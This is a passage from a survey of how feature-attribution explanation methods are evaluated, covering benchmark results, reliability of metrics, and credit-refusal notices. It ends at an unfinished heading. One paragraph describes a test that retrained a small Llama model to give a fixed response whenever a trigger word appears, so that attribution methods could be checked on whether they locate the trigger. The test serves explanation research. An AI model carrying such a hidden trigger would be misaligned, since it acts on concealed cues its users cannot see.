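Completeness can also prevent an attribution from showing how a model behaves between the baseline b and the input x. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider methods that are complete and give unused features an attribution of 0. If a model uses only one feature, such a method must give that feature the whole change in output, s(x) − s(b), which depends only on the outputs at those two points.

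The models s = x and s = 3x − 2x² both score 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so the attribution to x is 1 for both. But increasing x to 1.1 raises the first score to 1.1 and lowers the second to 0.88. Nobody can tell from the attribution whether increasing x would raise the score.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2024 for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear if its attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of its attributions for each. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties. If the range of possible models is rich enough, these methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how a model behaves near the input. This is because any rule that uses only the attribution must give the same answer for both models in the pair above, and that answer is wrong for one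 of them.

A complete attribution still shows exactly how much the score differs from the baseline's. The limit doesn't apply if the user knows the model is linear. Users can also find the answer that the attribution doesn't provide with other tools. The gradient, which isn't a complete attribution, is 1 for the first model and −1 for the second, and anyone who can run the model can try x = 1.1.

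Han and colleagues showed in 2022 that many explanation methods amount to fitting a simple model to the original model within some neighbourhood of the input, and proved that no method gives the best fit in every neighbourhood. For example, if a model's score is x², a slope of 2 fits best for tiny changes around x = 1, but it predicts that moving to 0 will lower the score by 2, when it really falls by 1. A slope of 1 gets that drop right but predicts a fall of 0.1 for a move to 0.9, where the true fall is 0.19. Any simple explanation that differs from the model is wrong for some inputs, and it will fit badly in a neighbourhood concentrated on them. Users can still choose a neighbourhood that contains the changes they care about.

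Günther and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be, and show that many popular explanations are not informative when that set is very complex. Suppose a user knows only that a model is differentiable, and learns that its score is 1 and its slope is 2 at x = 1. The score at 1.1 could still be any number, because the curve could bend sharply in between. If the user also knows that the slope changes by at most 2 per unit of x, the score at 1.1 must lie between 1.19 and 1.21. The same explanation is therefore informative when the user has good reason to think the model is simple.

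### Small explanations and sufficient ones

A smaller set of features is easier to read but usually preserves less of the model's score. In the four-feature model, the best single feature keeps none of the 20 points. The best pair whose score is known keeps 7, and the best set of three keeps 19. Including a third feature therefore makes a large difference here, while the fourth adds only one point.

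Logical sufficiency always trades off against brevity, because removing a feature from an explanation can break the guarantee that the decision will stay the same, while adding one cannot. The trade-off can fail when sufficiency is measured by keeping only the selected features and checking the model's score. If a film review contains the words "superb" and "slow", keeping only "superb" may give a higher positive score than keeping both, so the smaller set scores higher on sufficiency.

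Attributions have a similar conflict between low complexity and faithfulness, which Subhash and colleagues describe as common. If a model adds up four features that contribute 5 points each, the attribution (5, 5, 5, 5) is exactly right but has the highest possible entropy. The attribution (20, 0, 0, 0) satisfies completeness and has an entropy of 0, but its infidelity is 75 when features are removed one at a time.

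*Directly Optimizing Explanations for Desired Properties* (2024) argues that existing methods make such trade-offs without showing them to the user, and favours optimising explanations explicitly for the properties a task needs. This makes the trade-offs visible, but the result then depends on how well the chosen formulas measure those properties.

### Speed and accuracy

Most methods become more accurate with more computation, but at different rates. For s = x², with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients should return 1. A program that takes the gradient at the end of each of n equal steps returns 1 + 1/n, which is 1.05 with 20 steps and 1.003 with 300. The user can detect this error with little computation, because the attributions should add up to s(x) − s(b), where b is the baseline.

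SmoothGrad has no such check, and its error shrinks more slowly. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that the number of noisy copies needed for an error of at most ε grows with 1/ε², the same rate as for sampled Shapley values. The number of features matters much less, since going from 100 features to 10,000 raises the required number of copies by about 60%, if the user accepts a 5% chance of a larger error. In their experiments, they needed far fewer copies than the theory requires.

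The best noise level for robustness may depend on how many noisy copies of the input SmoothGrad averages. Agarwal and colleagues show that, with unlimited copies, doubling σ halves their limit on how fast the explanation can change. (Their limit, the largest gradient divided by 2σ, is too low. For s = |x|, whose gradient never exceeds 1, the explanation changes at a rate of about 0.8/σ near 0, not 0.5/σ. Correcting the limit requires only a larger constant, so doubling σ still halves it.) In their experiments, however, explanations became robust with fewer copies when σ was smaller. A user with little computing time may therefore get a steadier explanation by adding less noise.

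More computation only brings a method closer to the result it would give if computed exactly. Using 300 steps for integrated gradients makes the attributions more precise, but they will still be misleading if the baseline is.

### Criteria and measures that overlap

An evaluator who averages many measures can count the same property several times. For example, some researchers summarize the deletion curve by the average score after each removal, and others by the average drop. For (12, 3, 2, 1), the average score is 3.5 and the average drop is 20 − 3.5 = 16.5. The two figures rank all explanations of an input identically, so including both doubles the weight of the test without adding information.

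Other overlaps are only partial. Shanklin and colleagues sort eight measures by the kind of claim they test:

| Claim about the explanation | Measures |
|---|---|
| Its values match or track changes in the score | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Changing its top features moves the score | Comprehensiveness, average drop in score, PGI |
| Its top features are enough, or the others don't matter | Sufficiency, insertion area, PGU |

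Putting all eight measures on a common scale and averaging them would give the first claim a quarter of the weight and each of the other two three eighths, although nobody chose those weights. Averaging within each row first would avoid this. The measures in a row are still not interchangeable. In the four-feature model, comprehensiveness and the deletion curve ranked two attributions in opposite orders. Measures in different rows can also overlap. If a model has almost no interactions between features, comprehensiveness and sufficiency add up to nearly the same total for every set of features, so one can be estimated from the other.

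Among the measures of robustness, max-sensitivity is at most the Lipschitz estimate multiplied by the neighbourhood's radius. A low Lipschitz estimate therefore guarantees low max-sensitivity, but the reverse is not true.

Some researchers also treat robustness and low complexity as nearly the same, but whether they overlap depends on the formulas used to measure them. Yeh and colleagues suggest that low sensitivity is one kind of simplicity, and *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* uses "smoothness" and "complexity" interchangeably. If complexity is measured by entropy, however, a method that returns the attributions (5, 5, 5, 5) for every input is perfectly robust but has the highest possible complexity.

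A measure of faithfulness can also reward robustness. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) tests MeTFA, a procedure that stabilises existing explanations. For RISE and Score-CAM, MeTFA slightly worsened the ordinary insertion and deletion results but greatly improved "robust faithfulness", which the paper measures with modified versions of such tests. An evaluator who used the modified versions and added a separate robustness score would probably reward stability twice.

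## Benchmark results and the reliability of the measures

Researchers often use benchmarks to choose an explanation method. A benchmark applies many methods to the same models and inputs and scores them on several criteria. The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues covered 13 methods, 1,000 photographs and eight vision models (ResNet-50 and seven transformers). A method's rank on one model was often a poor predictor of its rank on another.

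### Thirteen methods on eight vision models

The table gives some of their results. Random points score 0.61 in the Pointing Game, which checks only a heatmap's highest point. A uniform heatmap has an energy score of 0.18, meaning that 18% of its energy falls inside the object's outline. Max-sensitivity measures instability, so lower is better. A dash means no score.

| Method | Pointing Game, ResNet-50 | Pointing Game, EfficientViT-B2 | Energy, ResNet-50 | Energy, EfficientViT-B2 | Max-sensitivity, ResNet-50 | Max-sensitivity, ViT-B/16 |
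|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.770 | 2.692 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.90 | – | – | 0.887 | 1.110 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.242 | 0.699 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.273 | 1.939 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.78 | – | – | 0.327 | 0.186 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – | 1.312 | 1.677 |
| Attention rollout | – | – | – | – | – | 0.090 |

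Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by Pointing Game score on each model and correlated the rankings. The correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.35, and it was 0.17 for ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2.

Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ account for much of the difference in rankings between models. Without them, the published scores give an average correlation of about 0.60 between models, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. The rankings of the other methods are therefore fairly consistent across models.

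Grad-CAM's Pointing Game score fell from 0.98 on ResNet-50 to 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, which is below chance. SmoothGrad's highest point fell on the object in 92% of images on the same model, so the model probably uses the object and Grad-CAM fails to show it. Grad-CAM assumes that each cell of the network's last grid describes the matching part of the image. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that EfficientViT breaks this assumption because its linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation, lets every cell use information from the whole image. That can't be the full explanation, because ordinary attention does the same in ViT-B/16, where Grad-CAM scored 0.93.

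Nishankar and colleagues computed the energy score for six gradient and Grad-CAM methods, all of which did worse on this measure. None put more than 60% of its heatmap on the object on any model. VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight models by energy score, but on only four by Pointing Game score.

Attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, but its Pointing Game score was 0.64, barely above chance. Its heatmaps were nearly flat, so there was little in them to change. RISE, the most stable method across all eight models, also produced very diffuse heatmaps.

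Some of the stability scores depend on a few images. Grad-CAM++ had an average max-sensitivity of 17.2 on ViT-B/16. When Nishankar and colleagues reran the test on 100 images, the average was 18.1 but the median was only 2.0, and one image scored 523. The rerun also used different software, which apparently mattered more for Grad-CAM, whose average fell from 1.94 to 0.27. The lower figure would make Grad-CAM one of the more stable methods on ViT-B/16.

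### Why faithfulness correlation could not separate the methods

Faithfulness correlation, which compares the summed attributions of random sets of pixels with the drop in score when those pixels are removed, averaged between −0.072 and 0.085 for every method on every model. Each set contained only 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or 0.4%, and removing so few scattered pixels probably hardly affects the score. Each image was also tested with only 20 sets. If attributions and score drops were unrelated, correlations from 20 pairs would have a standard deviation of about 0.23. The observed standard deviation between images was 0.22 to 0.25, so a single image's result was little better than noise.

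Nishankar and colleagues also point out that every method's average lies within this spread. That comparison is misleading because an average over 1,000 images, with a standard error of about 0.007, is much more precise than the result for one image. They provide better evidence with a Friedman test, which checks whether some methods rank consistently higher than others across models. The test showed no sign of this for faithfulness correlation (p = 0.57). They limit the conclusion to these settings, and larger sets of pixels might work better.

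The Friedman statistic χ² also shows how well the rankings from each measure carry over between models. With k methods and m models,

average correlation = (χ²/(k − 1) − 1) / (m − 1)

For the 11 methods that ran on all eight models, this gives the following values. The Pointing Game value matches the published 0.35.

| Measure | Average correlation between two models' rankings |
|---|---|
| Gini index (sparsity) | 0.74 |
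| Max-sensitivity | 0.38 |
| Pointing Game | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.18 |
| Faithfulness correlation | −0.02 |

The faithfulness estimate metric removes pixels in order of their attributions and correlates the attributions with the drops in the model's score. The two measures of faithfulness carried over worst, although faithfulness is the criterion most users care about. Sparsity carried over best, but largely because it reflects how coarse a method's heatmaps are.

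### Earlier comparisons

OpenXAI, a toolkit that Agarwal and colleagues released in 2022, made it easier to compare methods on shared data. It includes trained models, real datasets and a generator of artificial data. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) explain in *XAI-Units* that the correct attributions for the artificial data are those of the most accurate possible model. A trained model is imperfect and may reach its predictions differently. If it does, an accurate explanation of it would not match those attributions.

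Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, with 17 methods, 20 measures and 378,000 scores. Their data covered images, three-dimensional scans, and point clouds, which describe an object's shape by a set of points in space. They ranked the methods on each measure and averaged the ranks within each criterion. The table gives some of these averages, and lower is better. A method ranked at random would average 9 on images and 7.5 on point clouds.

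| Method | Faithfulness, images | Robustness, images | Complexity, images | Faithfulness, point clouds | Robustness, point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 5.9 | 4.2 | 17.0 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.5 | 8.3 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Saliency | 10.7 | 5.5 | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.0 | 6.5 | 12.0 | – | – |
| LIME | 14.7 | 14.5 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 13.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 14.3 | 14.5 | 14.3 | 7.0 | 9.0 |

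Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines taken from the data. Klein and colleagues recommend starting with it because it was consistently among the best methods for faithfulness and robustness. It ranked that well on images, but on point clouds it did no better than a random ranking would. Its heatmaps on images were also the most spread out of all 17 methods. Nishankar and colleagues tested it under its other name, GradientSHAP, and found it significantly less stable than RISE.

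Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually carried over well between datasets and models. The main exceptions were the Grad-CAM family and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which needs different rules for transformers. This agrees with the correlation of about 0.60 in the 2026 benchmark without the two Grad-CAM methods, although it seems to contradict the benchmark's low overall correlation of 0.35.

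### Tabular data

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, used LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which removes one feature at a time, to explain predictions on 32 datasets. The predictions came from logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, a form of boosted decision trees. They grouped the models into ten bands by accuracy, and the table shows the lowest and highest band averages for inputs that all three models classified correctly.

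| Method | Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) | Average sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.99 to 1.40 |
| Feature ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.28 to 0.64 | 0.07 to 0.64 |

Feature ablation scored much higher than the other methods on faithfulness estimate, but Pereira and colleagues note that the method and the measure work in much the same way. The three methods scored almost the same on selectivity, a kind of deletion curve. A researcher who reported only one of these measures would conclude either that feature ablation is far more faithful or that the choice of method barely matters.

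LIME was much more stable than KernelSHAP here, although both were among the least stable methods in the image comparison. Pereira and colleagues set LIME to count only samples very close to the input and fitted its coefficients with a penalty that pulls them towards zero. These settings could make the attributions small and stable without making them accurate, which would fit LIME's low faithfulness.

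The sensitivity figures are also inconsistent. In the most accurate band, LIME's average sensitivity was 0.374, higher than its max-sensitivity of 0.344. The largest change among a set of altered inputs can't be smaller than the average change, so the two measures can't have used the same altered inputs.

Pereira and colleagues found little connection between a model's accuracy and the quality of its explanations, and suggest that the complexity of the dataset matters more. Part of their evidence is a correlation of 0.71 between the number of features and the entropy of the attributions. But the maximum possible entropy also rises with the number of features, from 1.4 for 4 features to 7.5 for 1,776, so this correlation doesn't show that the explanations got worse.

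### Models whose correct explanation is known

Lee and colleagues avoided the problem of imperfect trained models by writing small neural networks by hand. Each network has one behaviour that might confuse an explanation method. In one, a yes-or-no feature changes the weight of another feature; in another, some features cancel the effect of others; and a third computes a logical "and". They also retrained a small Llama language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt.

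The table shows the average squared error for the three handwritten networks (lower is better) and the share of the attribution that fell on the trigger word (higher is better).

| Method | Interaction | Cancellation | Logical "and" | Trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.040 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.094 | – |
| LIME | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.064 | 0.367 |
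| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.355 | 0.135 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0.669 |
| Feature ablation | – | – | – | 1.000 |

Integrated gradients made no errors on two of the networks but did worst on the language model. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because the points on a straight line between two words have no meaning, whereas a number in a table can take values in between. On the cancellation network, both gradient-based methods often gave a score of zero to features that cancelled each other out, because the gradient inside the network was zero.

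KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same quantity, but on the logical "and", KernelSHAP had an error of 0.355 and Shapley value sampling had an error of 0.010. KernelSHAP probably used too few samples, since with enough samples it returns exact Shapley values even for nonlinear models. Lee and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the linear model that KernelSHAP fits.

Feature ablation scored perfectly on the language model partly because of the test's design. The model's response depended on a single word, and feature ablation removes one word at a time. If either of two trigger words were enough to produce the response, the method would miss both. On another version of the model, which responded to the trigger less reliably, no method assigned more than 0.08 of its attribution to the trigger word, though the methods ranked in the same order.

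Tests with known answers also exposed a software error that an ordinary benchmark might have shown only as a low ranking for DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT should ignore features that have no effect on the predicted class, but in a popular software library it had an average error of 62.9 on this test. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that the library applied in the wrong place, and correcting it reduced the error to zero.

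Even these answers depend partly on assumptions. Lee and colleagues worked out the correct attributions by replacing features with a baseline value, usually zero, and a different baseline could give different answers. They also acknowledge that results on handwritten networks may not hold for real ones.

### Findings that recur

LIME and KernelSHAP do poorly on images in most respects. Klein and colleagues ranked them near the bottom for both faithfulness and robustness, and Nishankar and colleagues found that LIME located objects well but was significantly less stable than RISE. The results of both methods depend on how the user divides an image into regions and on the number of samples. They can do much better with fewer features, and LIME had the best average rank for faithfulness on point clouds.

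Recommending "SHAP" is too broad, because methods based on Shapley values can perform very differently. In Klein and colleagues' tests on images, DeepLIFT SHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, had the best average rank for faithfulness (4.8), while KernelSHAP was second to last (14.3). On handwritten networks, the results for KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling differ almost as much.

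Gradient methods are harder to summarise because studies disagree about SmoothGrad. It had the best average rank in the 2026 Pointing Game results. It was also more stable than saliency on all eight models, which agrees with Yeh and colleagues' proof that smoothing limits max-sensitivity. But Klein and colleagues found that SmoothGrad mainly made heatmaps less complex and did not substantially improve faithfulness or robustness. In the 2026 benchmark, SmoothGrad's heatmaps were more spread out than saliency's on every model, so the two studies disagree about complexity as well.

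Grad-CAM is the clearest example of a method whose performance depends on the model. It locates objects well in most of the networks Nishankar and colleagues tested but fails in those with linear attention. Klein and colleagues also found that it did much worse on three-dimensional scans than on images, with an average faithfulness rank of 12.8 out of 17.

### Reliability tests from psychology

Comparing benchmarks shows that their results can conflict, but it doesn't show whether a particular measure works. Psychologists face a similar problem with questionnaires, because nobody can observe a person's true level of anxiety and compare it with the score. They distinguish validity, whether a test measures what it should, from reliability, whether it gives consistent results. A test must be reliable to be valid, but reliability isn't enough, because a test can consistently measure the wrong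 thing.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied this idea to measures of faithfulness. They adapted three kinds of reliability:

- Inter-rater reliability: whether a measure ranks the explanation methods in the same order on every image.
- Inter-method reliability: whether the images that get high scores with one method also get high scores with the others.
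- Internal consistency: whether different measures of faithfulness give similar scores to the same heatmaps.

They used Spearman correlations for the last two. For inter-rater reliability they used Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. If the rankings disagree 80% as much as random ones would, α is 0.2. A value of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking.

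Tomsett and colleagues tested four explanation methods and an edge detector on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They measured faithfulness by deleting pixels from most to least important, by deleting them in the reverse order, and by correlating attributions with the effects of removing single pixels. The scores varied widely and depended on whether the researchers replaced deleted pixels with the average colour or with random colours. The measures could be unreliable for individual heatmaps and did not appear to measure the same thing.

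These tests require a stronger assumption here than in psychology. A person's anxiety is the same whoever administers the questionnaire, but the best explanation method may differ between images. Saliency fails where the model's score has levelled off, and occlusion fails where two features can replace each other. A perfectly valid measure would rank saliency lower on images with the first problem and occlusion lower on images with the second, so its inter-rater reliability would be low.

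On inter-method reliability, *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) argues that different methods' scores should rise and fall together because the methods all explain the same model. But an image can be easy for one method to explain and hard for another.

High reliability can be misleading too. The area under a deletion curve depends partly on the score of the unaltered image. A photograph that the model labels with 99% confidence will usually have a larger area than one labelled with 40% confidence, whatever the order of removal. This difference between images would produce high inter-method reliability regardless of the quality of the explanations.

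When inter-rater reliability is low, a method's average score over 1,000 images may be precise, but users can infer little from it about whether that method gives the best heatmap for a particular scan.

### Reliability figures from 2026

*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu et al., 2026) applied similar tests to uncertainty attributions, which show how much each feature contributes to a model's uncertainty about its prediction. The tests used a wine dataset with 11 features and the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits.

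On the wine data, most measures ranked the methods fairly consistently from one input to the next. The average correlation was 0.77 for entropy and 0.76 for a measure of repeatability, but only 0.14 for relative input stability. Reliability also varied with the data. A deletion measure had an inter-method reliability of 0.82 on the wine data and below 0.5 on the digits data.

A consistent ranking is also easier to achieve when the methods differ widely. The wine comparison included LIME and SHAP, which did far worse than the others on repeatability.

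A poor explanation can score well on a measure. When Schiller and colleagues repeated the SHAP-based explanations of the wine data, the feature rankings were almost unrelated between runs (correlation about 0.01). Yet SHAP had the best (lowest) relative input stability, at 4.5, compared with about 24 to 26 for the gradient-based methods and LRP. This is probably because SHAP's attributions were nearly equal for all features, with an entropy of 2.378 out of a maximum of 2.398 for 11 features. Small random differences can completely reorder nearly equal attributions while changing each one by only a small percentage.

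Schiller and colleagues compared two measures of whether added uncertainty shows up in the explanation and found almost no correlation between them. One gives a feature an extreme value and checks whether that feature rises in the ranking. The other compares the attributions with a mathematical approximation. Since these are quite different tests, the low correlation doesn't show that either is faulty.

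### Measures of the same criterion

Stassin, Corduant and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability and Evaluation of Vision Transformers*, examined whether measures of the same criterion agree, using a vision transformer and 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They found little or no correlation between such measures and argued that averaging them into one score for the criterion is unfounded. For robustness, average and maximum sensitivity gave similar rankings of explanation methods, but the Lipschitz estimate gave a very different one. One method designed for transformers ranked second best on both sensitivity measures and second worst on the Lipschitz estimate.

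This conflict is surprising because the Lipschitz estimate differs from max-sensitivity mainly in that it divides by the size of the change in the input. When an evaluator adds random noise to about 150,000 colour values, that size is almost the same every time, so dividing by it should hardly affect the ranking. The disagreement probably comes from settings such as the amount of noise.

Some of the other disagreements may also be artificial. Stassin and colleagues describe two measures that both delete the highest-ranked pixels first, but say that a larger area under the curve is better for one and a smaller area is better for the other. If they ranked the methods this way, the two measures would produce opposite rankings even if their areas matched for every method. They also report that a random heatmap had the lowest complexity, as measured by entropy. A heatmap of random values between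 0 and 1 should be among the most complex, because its entropy by the usual formula is only about 0.2 below the maximum of 10.8.

The results of Klein and colleagues give firmer evidence of disagreement. On images, their published ranks for four measures of robustness correlate as follows.

| Pair of measures | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity | 0.94 |
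| Relative input stability and relative output stability | 0.99 |
| Max-sensitivity and relative input stability | 0.01 |

The measures of robustness fall into separate groups. Integrated gradients ranked first on the Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity, but 11th or 12th on the relative measures. Relative measures exaggerate changes in attributions that are close to zero, so they give sparse heatmaps worse scores. The five methods with the sparsest heatmaps ranked between 11th and 15th on all three relative measures, while expected gradients, which had the most spread-out heatmaps, ranked first on all three. KernelSHAP was an exception, ranking 16th despite its spread-out heatmaps.

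Three of the six measures in the average robustness rank are relative ones that rank the methods almost identically, so the average counts nearly the same result three times. Expected gradients has the best average robustness rank on images, but it ranked only 9th on the Lipschitz estimate and 7th on max-sensitivity.

Measures of faithfulness can disagree even more about a single method. An attention-based version of LRP ranked first of 17 on three of them, 16th on two and last on one. To find out how common such disagreement is, Klein and colleagues tested whether a method's ranks on different measures were closer together than random ranks would be. On images, the ranks passed this test in 44% of cases for faithfulness, 40% for robustness and 100% for complexity. About 10% would pass by chance. A failed test doesn't mean the ranks were random, since six or eleven measures provide little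 data. Agreement was strongest for KernelSHAP, largely because most measures ranked it near the bottom.

The three complexity measures agree perfectly, but that is no reason to trust them more. Klein and colleagues point out that all three ignore pixel positions, so they give higher complexity scores to the compact regions in Grad-CAM's heatmaps than to scattered single pixels.

### Testing the measures directly

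Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, warn that faithfulness results often change with the test's settings, and so may reflect the test more than the explanation. Two other approaches test whether a measure responds to the right things.

MetaQuantus, which Hedström and colleagues published in 2023, tests the reliability of a measure without known correct explanations. When the evaluator changes the model or the input slightly, a good measure should give nearly the same scores and rank the explanation methods in the same order. After a disruptive change, the scores should change clearly. MetaQuantus combines the results into one figure for each measure.

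A measure could do well on both parts and still be invalid. Suppose a measure multiplies the model's confidence by the sparsity of the heatmap. Slight noise would hardly affect it, and heavy noise would lower the confidence and therefore the result. It would also rank the methods consistently, but by sparsity rather than faithfulness.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025) tested faithfulness measures using decision trees trained on artificial images. A tree's splits show exactly which features it used, so the researchers could give each measure a perfect explanation and see how it scored. Every measure fell short of the expected value, and the best was off by 30%. The researchers concluded that current faithfulness measures are not reliable enough for practical use.

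This is more direct evidence than a correlation between measures, because it includes a right answer. But evaluators still have to decide what a perfect explanation of the tree should predict. In the four-feature model of Shanklin and colleagues, an attribution that is perfect for single features can get a poor score from a measure that removes pairs, even though the measure is working correctly.

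## Choosing criteria for a particular use

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) argues that the right balance between faithfulness and complexity depends on the task. In its lending example, a bank employee checking whether a model used applicants' gender needs an explanation that includes even small influences, but a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change may prefer to see only the largest ones.

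### One standard or many

*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an explanation as an attempt to fill a gap in someone's understanding. The gap depends on what the person already knows and is trying to do, so the choice of criteria should depend on these too. For faithfulness, Shanklin and colleagues also use the explanation's purpose to decide which claim about the model to test.

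Other considerations favour one standard set of measures. Nofshin and colleagues cite a survey that found over 100 formulas for properties of explanations, including more than 23 for robustness. Two studies that both report robustness may therefore have measured different things. Liao and colleagues support evaluation by purpose but complain that the lack of consensus holds the field back. A standard set would also stop developers from trying many measures and reporting only the most flattering.

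A separate standard for each kind of use could address both concerns, if evaluators agree on it before they see any results. United States law on credit refusals shows how much the purpose of an explanation can determine what such a standard should contain.

### Reasons for refusing credit

A US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements this duty, says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders may choose how to select the reasons and need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The US consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on notices for complex algorithms in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues note that the duty still applies.

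In 2022 Nair and colleagues, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed a procedure for writing these notices:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Calculate each factor's Shapley value, using the reference profile as the baseline and the log-odds of default as the score.
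4. Name the factors with the largest values.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure always picks the notice that does best on a version of faithfulness correlation:

Corr_D ( s(x) − s(x with D set to b), |N ∩ D| / k )

Here N is the set of k factors named in the notice, b is the reference profile and D is a random group of factors. A notice does well if the log-odds fall most when D contains many of the factors it names. With m factors in total, the probability of drawing a particular group is proportional to

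1 / [ (number of groups of that size) · |D| · (m − |D|) ]

The draw leaves out the empty group and the group of all m factors.

Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four factors. A short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments raise them by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley values are therefore 2, 2, 3 and 2.5. The table compares three possible notices.

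| Factors named | Average Shapley value | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and inquiries | 2.75 | 0.69 |
| Missed payments and credit history | 2.50 | 0.60 |
| Credit history and credit use | 2.00 | 0.43 |

The procedure chooses the first notice. Yet that notice omits credit history and credit use, and correcting either one alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor the notice lists. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

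Shanklin and colleagues argue that the legal setting justifies using a reference profile that the lender would only just approve. A notice explains why the lender refused credit instead of granting it, and one method in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Notices are also meant to help applicants see where they fell short. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a much stronger profile, with every feature at the favourable 75th percentile.

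The main reason an explanation gives can depend on the reference profile the applicant is compared with. Suppose each late payment adds 0.5 to the log-odds and each percentage point of credit use adds 0.03. An applicant has two late payments and uses 60% of the available credit. Compared with a barely approved profile with no late payments and 55% use, late payments contribute 1.0 and credit use contributes 0.15. Compared with a strong profile with no late payments and 10% use, credit use contributes 1.5 and becomes the main reason.

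The setting doesn't determine how to treat factors that interact. Shapley values divide a joint effect among the factors so that it isn't counted twice, but a notice doesn't report the size of each contribution, so the law doesn't require this division. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would have helped the applicant in the four-factor example. But this ranking would assign no effect to either of two problems if each alone is enough to trigger a penalty. A regulator could require one of the two rankings, but either would serve some applicants badly.

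### What people say they want

Liao and colleagues asked 35 XAI experts and 32 people with investment experience to rate the importance of 12 criteria for different uses of explanations, from 1 to 5. Each expert considered one of five applications, such as loans or medical diagnosis, and the investors considered an investment tool. The table gives the average ratings for four criteria. Only experts rated the first use.

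| Use | Faithfulness | Robustness | Ease of understanding | Covers everything the model uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a model | 4.61 | 4.27 | 3.94 | 3.67 |
| Judging what a system can do | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.24 | 3.45 |
| Making a decision | 4.22 | 3.88 | 4.07 | 3.34 |
| Adjusting a system | 4.31 | 4.09 | 3.72 | 3.76 |
| Learning about a subject | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.19 | 4.04 |
| Auditing a model | 4.66 | 3.97 | 3.60 | 4.28 |

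The experts' priorities varied significantly with the use but not with the application. However, the study had only about seven experts per application, so it could easily have missed differences between, say, loans and medicine.

Participants also valued criteria that researchers rarely measure. On average, they rated being open about an explanation's limits 4.27 and showing the model's uncertainty 4.20, close to the 4.31 they gave faithfulness. Compactness, which researchers measure often, averaged only 3.22. Experts and investors differed most on adapting explanations to the user's needs and preferences, which experts rated 3.14 and investors 3.88.

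Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings to weight a method's results for a given use. The ratings are so similar that using them directly as weights would have little effect. Suppose method A scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.5 for ease of understanding, while method B scores 0.6 and 0.9. For auditing, A's weighted total is 0.9 × 4.66 + 0.5 × 3.60 = 5.99, and B's is 6.04. B scores higher despite being much less faithful, even though participants rated faithfulness highest for auditing. Setting a minimum level of faithfulness would avoid this.

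Liao and colleagues acknowledge that these are opinions about imagined situations. The things people ask for may not help them, as the fraud analysts' ratings showed.

### Which properties help with which task

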